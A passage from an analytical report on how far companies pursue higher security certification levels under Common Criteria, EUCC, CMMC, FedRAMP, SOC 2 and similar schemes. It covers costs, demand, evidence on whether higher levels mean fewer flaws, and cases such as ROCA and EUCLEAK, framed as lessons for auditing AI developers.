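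Another of the three texts covers tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers drive and rest. Drivers carry these records on a smart card and may have a reason to falsify them. Neither drivers nor haulage companies can be relied on to pay for strong security, so it makes sense for the law to require it. One of the first two EUCC certificates went to a tachograph card, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*.

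The EU scheme only recommends profiles for passports, but a government can require one of them when it buys passports. The Commission also recommends six profiles for payment terminals, but the payment industry has its own evaluation schemes, such as the one run by EMVCo, the card networks' technical body. A payment card may therefore have to pass a demanding evaluation that is not included in a count of EALs.

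### Reusing the chip's certificate

A smart card is built in layers, with hardware from a chip maker at the bottom, an operating system above it, and applets on top that provide the functions of a passport or a signature card. Under the EU scheme, a laboratory can evaluate an upper layer as a "composite product", building on the certificate for the layer below. The laboratory that examined the lower layer has to share the relevant information with the laboratory evaluating the upper one.

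NXP's SN300 B2 is a secure element, a chip that protects keys inside a larger device. It received an EAL5+ certificate in June 2023, according to TrustCB. In January 2026, NXP's JCOP operating system received an EAL5+ certificate as a composite product on the same type of chip. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) lists the laboratory as TÜV Informationstechnik, which had also evaluated the chip.

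Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluating a chip costs $1 million and evaluating each card built on it costs another $0.2 million. Evaluating twenty different cards would cost $24 million if laboratories had to examine the chip again every time, but $5 million if they could reuse the chip's evaluation.

Reuse also gives chip makers a reason to seek a high level. A card's security depends on its chip, so a chip examined at EAL4 is a poor basis for a card that needs EAL5. A chip maker that wants to supply every card maker has to meet the highest level any of them needs.

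### Other reasons chips are cheaper to certify

Chips sell in very large numbers, which spreads out the cost of an evaluation. A 2 million dollar evaluation (another invented figure) would add two cents to the price of each chip if 100 million were sold, but 2,000 dollars to the price of each firewall if 1,000 were sold.

A chip's circuits also stay the same after manufacture, whereas software makers often have to release security fixes. Under the EU scheme's 2025 amendment, fixing an exploitable vulnerability counts as a major change and requires re-evaluation, while smaller changes only go through a maintenance procedure. The amendment also lets a certification body certify a series of similar products together, which should help chip makers with many variants. DeLong and Rushby had criticised the older system for handling product families badly.

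Europe has laboratories with long experience of this work. SGS Brightsight alone evaluated 81 products of all types in 2024, about a fifth of the world total, according to jtsec. The EU scheme sets minimum requirements for laboratories that examine smart cards and gives them shared methods for rating attacks. It also sets out a shared way to reuse audits of development sites, so a factory doesn't need a new inspection for every product.

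Shared methods should also make governments more willing to recognise each other's deep searches, because the results depend less on which laboratory did the work. The EU scheme's recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, describe smart cards as a separate "technical domain" because much of their security depends on specialised hardware.

Before EUCC, European countries recognised each other's certificates under the SOG-IS agreement. Seventeen member states used the SOG-IS evaluation framework, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme on Common Criteria (EUCC)*. A high certificate counted for more abroad under SOG-IS than under the worldwide arrangement, which usually treats anything above EAL2 as EAL2. For example, the Vietnamese company MK Smart had its passport chip software certified in Spain at EAL5+, with recognition under SOG-IS, according to Biometric Update's *MK Smart,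 Aventra gain high-assurance certifications for digital identity markets*.

These advantages lower the cost of a high certificate but don't create customers for it. STMicroelectronics and NXP, for instance, also make chips for connected devices, and TrustCB's *SESIP Certificates* lists several of them at levels 1 to 3 of SESIP, a separate scheme for such platforms. SESIP levels don't convert directly into EALs, and some of the chips may have other certificates too. But the same companies, often with the same laboratories, evidently choose deeper examination for some markets than for others.

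### The EU scheme

EUCC began operating on 27 February 2025, about a year before it fully replaced the national schemes. It is voluntary, although other laws can require a certificate, and it does not allow developers to assess their own products.

The scheme's two levels, "substantial" and "high", depend on the step of vulnerability analysis, not on the EAL.

| Step of vulnerability analysis | EALs that include it | EU level | Products that can apply |
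|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EAL1 | Substantial | Any |
| 2 | EAL2, EAL3 | Substantial | Any |
| 3 | EAL4 | High | Any |
| 4 | EAL5 | High | Mainly those in a listed technical domain or with a listed profile |
| 5 | EAL6, EAL7 | High | Mainly those in a listed technical domain or with a listed profile |

The last column shows an obstacle for developers of all but a few product types. There are two technical domains, one for smart cards and similar devices and one for "hardware devices with security boxes", which includes payment terminals and the vehicle units of tachographs. A product that is in neither domain and has no listed profile can get step 4 or 5 only in exceptional cases. The certification body must justify the exception, propose an evaluation method, and wait for the national authority's decision before issuing the certificate.

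A firewall maker can obtain EAL4 in the ordinary way but needs special permission for EAL5. In the United States, it cannot get an EAL at all. Developers' preferences therefore only partly explain why high-level certificates are rare for general software, though such certificates were rare before this restriction too.

The restriction may also help explain why Arbit renewed the EAL7 certificate for its data diode in March 2026, just before the national schemes closed. Under EUCC, Arbit might have had to argue that a diode belongs to one of the two domains, or ask for an exception. Thales renewed at about the same time, but it makes smart cards and would not have had to do either.

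EUCC also reduces what a developer can gain from the last few EALs. The label on a certified product shows "substantial" or "high" and the step of vulnerability analysis. A chip at EAL4+ with step 5 and a chip at EAL7 would both be labelled "high" and "5". A buyer would have to read the certificate or the report to see the difference.

### Early evidence

ENISA's official list, *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, had 36 entries in early June 2026 and 112 in late July. The pace of growth is uncertain because different language versions of the list showed different totals that summer. By comparison, jtsec's figures imply that national schemes in EU countries issued 224 certificates in 2024. Developers could still use those schemes until March 2026, so EUCC's slow start doesn't show that it has reduced demand.

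So far the new scheme has mainly attracted products that developers already certified. Among 49 of the earlier certificates on ENISA's list, 43 cover chips, smart cards or trusted platform modules (chips that check whether a computer's software has been altered). Only three cover network or data-centre products, two from Cisco and one from Huawei.

The levels follow the same division:

| Product | Date | Level | Step of vulnerability analysis | EU level |
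|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXP JCOP 7.x with embedded SIM | August 2025 | EAL4+ | 5 | High |
| NXP JCOP 8.x/9.x with embedded SIM | August 2025 | EAL4+ | 5 | High |
| Cisco Intersight Virtual Appliance | September 2025 | EAL2+ | 2 | Substantial |
| Huawei ATN routers | November 2025 | EAL2+ | 2 | Substantial |
| NXP JCOP 8.x/9.x | January 2026 | EAL5+ | 5 | High |

TrustCB certified JCOP 7.x and Cisco's product 16 days apart, and SGS Brightsight evaluated both, so Cisco had access to a laboratory capable of a much deeper examination. Cisco could have applied for EAL4 without special permission, but apparently saw no reason to.

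Other developers of general products have made similar choices. atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* reports that a file-erasing program was certified as "substantial" at EAL2+. H3C (2026), which makes network equipment, presented the "substantial" certificate for its wireless products as a distinction because few network products have an EUCC certificate. H3C has an interest in saying that such certificates are rare, but ENISA's list supports the claim.

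Private firms now compete for some of the certification work. ENISA's list names DEKRA, SGS Brightsight and TrustCB as certification bodies alongside the French and German agencies. DEKRA and SGS Brightsight also appear as laboratories. Developers could in theory look for a lenient certifier, but shared evaluation methods make that harder, and the certificates issued so far show no sign of it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

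The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law that sets security requirements for most products with digital components. It divides these products into classes, which Malatras (2025), an ENISA presentation, summarises as follows.

| Class | Examples | How the maker shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Smart speakers, hard drives, photo-editing software | Self-assessment |
| Important, class I | Password managers, operating systems | Harmonised standards (common European specifications) |
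| Important, class II | Firewalls, hypervisors | Third-party assessment |
| Critical | Smart cards, smart meters, hardware devices with security boxes | EUCC certificate |

About 90% of the products covered are in the default class, so their makers need no external audit. The remaining 10% fall into the other three classes.

The act is therefore unlikely to bring many new developers to the highest level. It directs smart cards towards a scheme that their makers already use. The largest change may be for makers of firewalls and hypervisors, who will need a third-party assessment, though not necessarily a high-level one, even if no customer asks for it.

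A certificate would be more valuable if it also satisfied the act. ENISA has proposed how an EUCC certificate could cover a product's obligations under the act. In January 2026 the Commission proposed letting companies voluntarily use certification to show compliance with EU legislation in general, according to Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026). In the choice model, this would raise R, the profit from having a certificate, at the lowest level that the laws accept, but would add nothing at higher levels.

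The act could also draw money away from certification. A talk at the 2026 ICCC notes that manufacturers increasingly prioritise the new European rules, and asks whether this is changing how many products they certify.

### Do developers exceed the required level?

Rules don't seem to fully explain the pattern, because many chip makers appear to go beyond the required level. By jtsec's count, France, the Netherlands and Germany issued 171 certificates at EAL4 or above in 2024, and 121 of them (71%) were above EAL4. If the wallet rules, which require EAL4 and step 5, are typical, most of these developers went one or two EALs higher than required.

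That does not fit the simplest version of the choice model well. But a chip that goes into many products may have to meet stricter requirements than the wallet rules. A government, card maker or payment company can require EAL5 in a tender even when the law would accept EAL4.

The extra levels may also be fairly cheap for a chip maker, because they mainly require stricter evidence about the design. The wallet rules already make it pay for the deepest search for weaknesses. Chip makers use the formal policy models that EAL6 requires. The move to the 2022 version of Common Criteria threatened to make those models unavailable under some existing chip and Java Card profiles, so the Commission added temporary rules to avoid disrupting the market.

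Other developers stop at EAL4. The July 2025 Common Criteria list had 712 current certificates for chips and smart cards but only 529 certificates of any kind at EAL5 or above, so at least 183 of the chip and card certificates, about a quarter, were below EAL5. NXP certified JCOP 8.x/9.x at EAL5+ without an embedded SIM and at EAL4+ with one, on the same type of chip. It may have chosen the lower level because customers for embedded SIMs don't require more, or because the added software would have been harder to describe in the way EAL5 requires.

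A certificate can also help with marketing. The Finnish company Aventra advertises that it is the only Nordic maker of smart cards with an EAL4+ certificate, although EAL4+ is common among its larger competitors. A company with few certified rivals nearby may get as much attention from EAL4+ as from EAL5+.

Looking only at the EAL makes it easy to overstate how far a developer exceeds the requirement. A chip maker that has to meet step 5 on vulnerability analysis cannot exceed it, because step 5 is the highest.

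## How far do companies go when the audit covers the whole organisation?

A chip's certificate covers one version of one product. Other schemes examine how a whole company protects its information, including its staff, networks and suppliers, which is closer to what an AI developer would face. Because companies change, these schemes usually rely on repeated audits or on a yearly statement from management that nothing important has lapsed.

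The largest recent attempt to get companies to undergo outside security audits is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a US programme for defence contractors. Its requirement was about to give tens of thousands of companies a reason to pay for an audit, but the defence department (now also called the Department of War) suspended it in July 2026.

### Three levels for defence contractors

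US defence contractors have had to follow detailed security rules since 2016, but the contract clause imposing them did not provide for the defence department to check compliance before awarding a contract. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that companies did not follow the rules consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The department set up CMMC the next year to verify compliance. The final rule of October 2024 cut the programme's levels from five to three, according to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Final Rule Published*.

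| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 (self) | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | The company itself, every three years |
| 2 (third party) | The same, if it is defence-related | The same 110 | An accredited assessment firm, every three years |
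| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 more | A defence department team, every three years |

The two versions of Level 2 differ only in assurance. Both have the same 110 requirements, but in the third-party version an outsider checks that the company meets them. Level 3 raises both assurance and protection. It adds 24 requirements meant to stop well-resourced attackers who try to stay hidden in a network for a long time. The department picked these requirements from a NIST list of 35.

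The official who runs a defence project sets the required level for each contract, based on how sensitive the information is, and a company below that level cannot win the contract. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) allows a company to hold a higher level than the contract requires, but the higher level does not make the company any more eligible.

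### Forecasts and certificates

The department estimated in the 2025 rule that CMMC would eventually affect 337,968 companies. It does not track bidders or subcontractors, so it started from 28,164 companies that win contracts, assumed two bidders for each contract, and added five subcontractors for each bidder. GAO puts the whole defence supply base at about 200,000 companies, so the total is probably too high, and the shares at each level are more useful.

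The department expected about 209,540 companies, or 62%, to need Level 1, according to JD Supra's *Ready or Not, CMMC Is Here*. A Business Wire press release from CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, gives an estimate of 118,000 companies, or 35%, for Level 2 certification. If both figures come from the same forecast, about 10,400 companies remain for Level 2 self-assessment and Level 3 together, so at most about 3% of the companies would have needed the highest level even with the programme in full force.

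The number of Level 2 certificates grew quickly from a very low base. ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025), a contractor-services page, shows 89 successful third-party assessments by April 2025 and 269 by July. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* reports 932 certificates by February 2026, including 36 conditional ones, which gave companies up to 180 days to close remaining gaps. PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update* puts the total at about 1,100 two months later.

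That is less than 1% of the companies that were expected to need one. But most contracts were not due to require third-party certification until 10 November 2026, so these companies were early. Of the 277 assessments finished by July 2025, 269 succeeded, which suggests that companies hired an assessor only once they were fairly sure of passing.

### What Level 2 costs

The department's own estimates, as DefenseScoop reported them from the proposed rule, cover one assessment and three yearly statements:

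| | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, self-assessment | Over $37,000 | Nearly $49,000 |
| Level 2, third-party assessment | Nearly $105,000 | About $118,000 |

On these figures, the outside audit adds a little under $70,000 in costs for a company of either size. A large manufacturer can afford this far more easily than a machine shop can, and small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defence supply base.

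The Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small firms, estimated much higher costs for a small company, at $593,800 with a third-party assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. These figures presumably include meeting the 110 requirements as well as proving compliance. If so, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside audit. The comparison is rough, because companies that need an outside assessment may have more to protect than those that don't.

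One real quotation falls between the two sets of estimates. The chief executive of SmartCert, a company with five employees, told a congressional hearing in November 2026 that it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor's fee and any fixes needed to pass. That is about $40,000 per employee.

The cost depends heavily on how much of the company the audit has to cover. Witnesses at the same hearing complained that the government marks too much information as sensitive (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). A company may then have to secure every system that handles a set of documents, even if only a few pages need protection. The problem also affects suppliers. A workshop that heat-treats metal parts, for example, needs the engineering drawings, and it is hard to remove the sensitive details without making the drawings useless.

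Two of the witnesses proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive files without building their own protected systems. This would keep the part that needs examination small, as with the data diodes at EAL7.

CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reports that some suppliers told Reuters the costs and long waits for audits were making them reconsider defence work altogether. The choice model predicts this when a rule requires a level that a company cannot reach at a profit. But there seems to be no count of the companies that left, and those that complained had an interest in getting the rule changed.

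### What happened when the department lifted the rule

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the next phase of CMMC and began a 60-day review. Under the DoD chief information officer's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, new contracts may require only self-assessment at Level 1 or 2, and officials must remove third-party and Level 3 requirements from existing contracts and open tenders. A binding order followed on 3 September, and the pause was still in force at the November hearing.

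The department has dropped most of the checking, but the 110 security requirements still apply. Only Level 3 assessments that were already scheduled may go ahead, according to Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program*, an article by lawyers. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has argued that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment only shows a company's position on one day.

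The pause is close to the test proposed for the choice model: if companies seek certificates only because buyers require them, demand should fall.

Contractors' efforts to get CMMC certification appear to have fallen only a little so far, despite the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports on a summer 2026 survey of contractors by Redspin, a company that carries out CMMC assessments. About 78% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it, and 22% had delayed or slowed down. Three-quarters saw value in Level 2 beyond being allowed to bid.

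These answers are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. The 78% includes companies that had already paid for certification. Others may expect the requirement to return and not want to start again. Redspin earns money from assessments, so its customers and contacts may be more interested in certification than most contractors are.

The requirement may not have changed for many subcontractors, because a large contractor can insist on certification whether or not the government does. Only 23% of the large contractors in the survey said they were relaxing their demands, and 40% were undecided. Among subcontractors, 11% had heard from their main customer that it had paused its requirements, and 77% had heard nothing about the pause.

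Some companies also use the certificate to find new customers. Brillient, an IT contractor, announced its Level 2 certificate in late November, four months into the pause. In its press release, the company presents the certificate as proof for agencies and manufacturers and invites companies seeking a certified partner to contact it (Brillient, 2026). Brillient may have started the process before July, however. The number of new certificates in 2027 will be a better guide than the survey or the press releases, because most of the work that began under the old rule should be finished by then.

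### Self-assessment with penalties

The government can also punish companies that overstate their security. In November 2026 two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle claims that they had billed the government while knowing they did not meet its security requirements. Part of the case concerned inaccurate self-assessments. The government did not identify a specific break-in, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

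In the choice model, this risk raises L, the loss a company avoids by being audited. For a company facing a possible $13 million settlement, an audit that costs an extra $70,000 would pay for itself if it made the settlement about half a percentage point less likely. Most small suppliers would face much smaller claims, and a certificate does not guarantee immunity. Penalties like this give a company a reason to get an outside check at the level a contract already requires, but little reason to seek a higher level.

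### Cloud services

Cloud providers that sell to US federal agencies go through the FedRAMP programme, which has long had low, moderate and high levels based on how much damage a breach would do. The high level is for information whose loss could be catastrophic, such as some law enforcement and emergency service data. It requires more controls than the lower levels, and stricter versions of some of them. An accredited outside firm traditionally assesses the provider, and a government agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

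Many buyers need only the middle level. Defence contractors that store protected information with an outside cloud provider, for example, must ensure that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. A provider at High would be acceptable, but could not expect those contractors to pay more. A provider's reason to seek High therefore depends on agencies that hold the most sensitive data.

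France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, took a different approach with SecNumCloud, a demanding qualification for cloud providers. It has only one level, so a provider cannot stop at an easier one. French policy directs state bodies towards qualified providers for particularly sensitive data, which creates demand for the qualification.

SecNumCloud also requires the provider to be protected against laws from outside the EU, such as those that let a foreign court order it to hand over data. This limits who can own and control the provider, which better engineering cannot change. Even a US cloud company with excellent security has to work through a European-controlled partner that runs the service. A small number of qualified providers would therefore not show that the others have weak security or don't want the qualification.

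### A cheap step up: Cyber Essentials Plus

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme covers five basic areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. For the ordinary certificate, a company fills in a questionnaire and a certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's computers and systems.

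Cyber Essentials and Cyber Essentials Plus require the same controls, as do the two versions of CMMC Level 2, so the Plus certificate adds assurance but not protection. Plus is the top level of its scheme, but it is far less demanding than CMMC Level 3, so a company that holds it has not had anything close to the deepest audit available.

### What private customers ask for

Business customers ask software companies for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate before they sign a contract, so companies get them without a law requiring it. Frontier AI developers have them too.

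For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. An accredited certification body audits the company and either grants or refuses the certificate. If it grants the certificate, it returns for smaller audits in the following years.

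SOC 2 is an exception to the usual pattern because its higher type, Type 2, is widely used. Large customers often insist on it, and a company that already has the controls can reach it mainly by running them for longer and keeping records. A top level can be popular if buyers ask for it and it takes only a little more work than the level below.

But Type 2 is not a very deep examination. The company has a lot of freedom in choosing its own controls, and the auditor does not have to imitate a highly capable attacker. There are several likely reasons why no general private level has grown up above it:

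- Many customers use the report as a filter. A purchasing department needs to know that a supplier has one, and a more thorough report would not change its decision.
- Customers who want more can ask for it directly. A bank can send its own questionnaire, commission a penetration test or write a right to audit into the contract. The supplier then satisfies that bank without needing a new public certificate.
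- A stricter certificate would be useful to suppliers only if many customers asked for the same one. Each customer would rather let others do the persuading, and would still benefit if they succeeded.
- Auditors compete for clients who pay them. A firm that offered a much harder audit under the same name would probably lose business to the others.

The third problem is easier to solve where a few buyers have a lot of power. The payment card networks require the largest merchants to undergo detailed security assessments, while many smaller merchants can assess themselves. Merchants comply because they need to accept cards. In US healthcare, a private organisation called HITRUST offers certificates at three levels, and some large health companies have asked their suppliers to get one. In both cases the buyers work in one industry, face similar risks and can agree on what to ask for, whereas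 the customers of a general software company have much less in common.

| Scheme | Levels | What the top level adds | Who assesses the top level | Main source of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | 1, 2, 3 | 24 more requirements and a government audit | Defence department | Defence contracts, until the suspension |
| FedRAMP | Low, moderate, high | More and stricter controls | Accredited firm, then an agency | Federal agencies |
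| SecNumCloud | One | No lower level to compare | Approved evaluator, then ANSSI | French public bodies |
| Cyber Essentials | Basic, Plus | Hands-on tests of the same controls | Certification body | Public contracts and business customers |
| SOC 2 | Type 1, Type 2 | Evidence that controls worked over time | Accounting firm | Business customers |
| ISO 27001 | One | No lower level to compare | Accredited certification body | Business customers |

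### Requirements, money and assessors

A top tier may be small because few companies have to reach it, few can afford it, or there are too few assessors. All three reasons apply in CMMC, but at different levels.

Few companies seek Level 3 mainly because few are required to have it. The department expected at most about 3% of companies to need it. The rest would have gained very little from the assessment, even if it had been free and assessors had been plentiful.

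Affordability matters more at Level 2, where the department was going to require certification from a third of the companies. Some of them could not easily pay for it and still make a profit on defence work. Subsidies or a smaller audit scope could help these companies, but would not increase demand at Level 3.

Assessors were also scarce at Level 2, with only 103 authorised assessment firms in April 2026. Certifying 118,000 companies every three years would take more than 39,000 assessments a year, but in early 2026 the number of certificates was growing by about 1,000 a year. The gap was partly due to low demand, because many companies had not yet asked for an assessment. But suppliers were complaining of long waits even before the requirement took effect, and experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the programme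 needed thousands of assessors.

The often-quoted figure of about 100 assessors seems to count firms, not people. The number of certified individual assessors rose from 314 in February 2025 to 455 in July, as one would expect when a new rule is likely to create work for them.

The timetable made it hard for assessment firms to keep up with demand. The number of small companies affected by CMMC at any level was due to rise from 1,104 in the first year to 18,554 in the third and 229,818 in the fourth, according to BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*. Assessment firms would have had to hire and train people well before most customers arrived, and trust the government not to change its plans. GAO found that the department had not documented how it would deal with a shortage. Officials said they could waive the requirement if necessary, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine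 the programme.

The Small Business Administration also warned that having so few assessors for so many companies would raise the price of certification and delay contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained*. These complaints were about Level 2, but the department responded by suspending the Level 3 requirement too, even though Level 3 would have applied to few companies and used the government's own assessors.

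## Are products with higher certificates more secure?

Buyers lose little by dropping outside assessments that add little security. Likewise, they lose little by accepting an EAL4 certificate instead of EAL7 if the product is just as secure. Some parts of a deeper evaluation seem to be associated with less severe flaws, but there is almost no evidence about the highest level.

### Matching certificates with known flaws

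The largest attempt to answer this question is *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), by a Czech university team. The team built a tool that matches Common Criteria certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of publicly reported flaws that lists affected products by maker, name and version. The tool accepts a match if the maker is identical, the version agrees and the names are similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of them correct.

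Of 5,356 current and archived certificates, 362 (about 7%) covered a product with at least one known flaw. The real share is probably higher, because many flaws never enter the catalogue and the software could match only 13% of the certificates to any product listed there.

The researchers then tested whether products certified to stricter requirements had fewer or less severe flaws, counting only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 means that a stricter requirement always goes with fewer or milder flaws and 0 means no such relationship.

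| Requirement | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL as a whole | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Configuration management (control over versions of code and documents) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Procedure for fixing flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

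The EAL has practically no relationship with the number of flaws. Janovsky and colleagues call its relationships with severity strong, but a correlation of −0.28 means the level accounts for only about 8% of the variation in severity rankings. The severity figures rest on at most 362 certificates, because products without a known flaw have no average severity.

Configuration management correlates with severity as strongly as vulnerability analysis does. This is probably because careful developers do both, or because each EAL bundles the two, since keeping track of versions is unlikely to prevent severe flaws as well as searching for them does.

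The requirement for a flaw-fixing procedure correlates with more known flaws, while the other requirements correlate with fewer. The researchers tested only for correlations in the expected direction, so they don't report this one as a finding. A plausible explanation is that developers with a good procedure for handling flaws also publish more of them, so a count of known flaws partly measures how open the developer is.

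### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

Different types of product tend to be certified at different levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every operating system has 20 known flaws and every data diode has none, whatever their certificates. If all the operating systems are certified at EAL4 and all the diodes at EAL7, the level will correlate perfectly with the number of flaws, even though certification prevented none of them.

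Popularity can distort the result in the other direction. Researchers look for flaws in widely used products, so one at EAL4 may have more known flaws than an obscure product at EAL2 that nobody has tried to attack.

The matching also ignores the scope of the evaluation. One maker obtained a certificate for a network camera on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to its local network, but a flaw in the camera's network interface would still count against the certificate. Janovsky and colleagues accept this because buyers generally expect a certificate to cover the whole product.

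The biggest gap in the evidence is at the highest levels. The study excluded smart cards because that industry rarely reports flaws through the catalogue. It had found only two distinct smart card flaws, affecting 23 certificates. Since chips and smart cards hold most of the certificates at EAL5 and above, the correlations mainly describe products at EAL4 and below.

In any case, EAL7 is too rare for statistics of this kind. Only five EAL7 certificates were in force in July 2025. If the level made no difference and each certificate had the average 7% chance of a known flaw, there would be about a 70% chance that none of the five had one.

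### Serious flaws in highly certified chips

Individual cases can at least show what a deep evaluation may miss. Two of the best documented involve Infineon, a German chip maker.

RSA encryption depends on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is part of the public key, and working out the primes from it should take too long to be practical. Infineon's software library chose primes with a recognisable structure, which made the task much easier. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) estimates that recovering a private key would cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key, a common length. The attacker needs only the public key, not physical access to the device.

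According to RSA's company blog post *ROCA BLAMING INFINEON IS THE EASY WAY OUT* (2017), the smart card chip and its firmware had an EAL5+ certificate, and the related trusted platform module had EAL4+. The faulty library was within the scope, because Infineon certificates from 2012 list it among the chip's components. Nobody reported the flaw until early 2017. Nemec and colleagues found it by studying the statistics of many keys that the cards had generated, without taking a chip apart, and an evaluation laboratory could have done the same.

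Card makers reuse chip certificates, so one mistake affected many certified products. The sec-certs tool linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that refer to those 16. Estonia's identity cards used the faulty library. A memo to EU members in June 2017 described the problem but named only two other products and a company that built on Infineon's chip. In early September, shortly before local elections with electronic voting, Estonia's government learned that its cards were affected.

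In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published a different flaw in Infineon's library, known as EUCLEAK. When an affected chip signs a message, the time one calculation takes depends on a secret number. An attacker with physical access can measure that time, work out the private key and clone the device. In a passage that a reader posted under Schneier on Security's *yubikey side channel attack* (2024), Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. The vulnerable code went through about 80 evaluations in that time, at step 4 of vulnerability analysis for trusted platform modules and step 5 for the other products.

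EAL7 also requires step 5, so EUCLEAK is fairly direct evidence about the deepest search that Common Criteria offers. If each of the 80 evaluations had independently had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, there would have been a 98% chance that at least one found it. Either the chance was far below 5%, or the evaluations were not independent. Laboratories that rely on earlier results, or test for the same known attacks, will tend to miss the same flaws.

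EUCLEAK's official severity score is only 4.9 out of 10, and an attacker may also need a PIN or password, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. Anyone who judged products by average severity would rate a chip with this flaw as fairly secure. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's BSI apparently had the flaw and needed new certificates with updated software. The BSI said that official German documents did not use the affected combination of chip and library, according to heise online. Infineon still obtains certificates at this depth. In 2026 the BSI certified a family of its smart card chips at EAL5+ with step 5, according to a certificate on sec-certs.

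A flaw can also arise when one certified product uses another. The Athena IDProtect smart card, which France certified in 2012, used a certified Atmel toolbox with two sets of cryptographic functions. One set was secure, while the other was faster but had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use. The toolbox's security target made this clear, but the card's developer probably used the fast set by mistake. Researchers discovered the resulting leak in 2019.

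IBM's 4758 cryptographic processor is a rare example of a product with a top-level certificate. It met the highest US government standard for physical tamper resistance, but attackers easily broke it through the software running on it, according to *System Evaluation and Assurance*. The evaluators had examined only the tamper-resistant platform.

These cases do not show that evaluation is useless. Most flaws that evaluators find and developers fix before a product goes on sale never become public. Researchers also have good reason to attack chips that protect passports and signatures, so flaws in those chips are more likely to be discovered.

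### Laboratories paid by the developer

Ross Anderson blames part of the problem on who pays for the evaluation. Under the Orange Book, the US government evaluated products at its own expense. A later European scheme made the developer pay, and Common Criteria kept that arrangement. A developer can therefore look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest.

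In Anderson's example of the electronic tachograph, French officials wrote a lenient protection profile and sent it to a British laboratory, which took the job even though it knew nothing about smart cards. NASA, by contrast, has critical software checked by a contractor that competes with the company that built the system. The contractor's pay depends on how many bugs it finds.

Defenders of the current system can reply that national bodies supervise the laboratories. Germany's BSI can carry out an evaluation itself, according to one of its reports on sec-certs. A national body can also withdraw the licence of a laboratory that cuts corners, which is a serious threat to a company whose business depends on that licence.

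Anderson doubts that the threat is credible. In 2001 he could see no usable way for an outsider with solid evidence of a laboratory's incompetence to get it removed. Six years later he and his colleagues found that card payment terminals were insecure despite evaluations under both Visa's scheme and Common Criteria. Visa refused to withdraw its certification. The British government said that the Common Criteria evaluation was not its problem, because nobody had registered the evaluation with the government. The terminals therefore had no national certificate to lose, which makes them a weak test of official supervision. But the sellers could still call them "CC evaluated", and few buyers would notice that this did not mean certified.

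It is unclear how often national bodies have withdrawn a licence for poor work. They rarely seem to end certificates early because of known flaws. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, and only two had a flaw in the catalogue.

They also read 25 maintenance updates for products in which flaws had become known. One developer took three years to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified. Several others dismissed flaws as outside the evaluated part of the product but gave their reasons only in a confidential report, so an outsider cannot tell whether the reasons were good or the supervision was lax.

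Changing who pays for evaluations would help with lenient laboratories, and with lenient auditors of AI developers, but it would not help find flaws that honest evaluators don't know how to look for.

### What a proof rules out

The best argument for the highest level is the proof, since EAL6 already includes an equally deep search for vulnerabilities. A tester can try only some of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. For example, a buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into an area of memory than fits there, which may let an attacker take control. If a developer proves that the code can never do this, no input can cause an overflow as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

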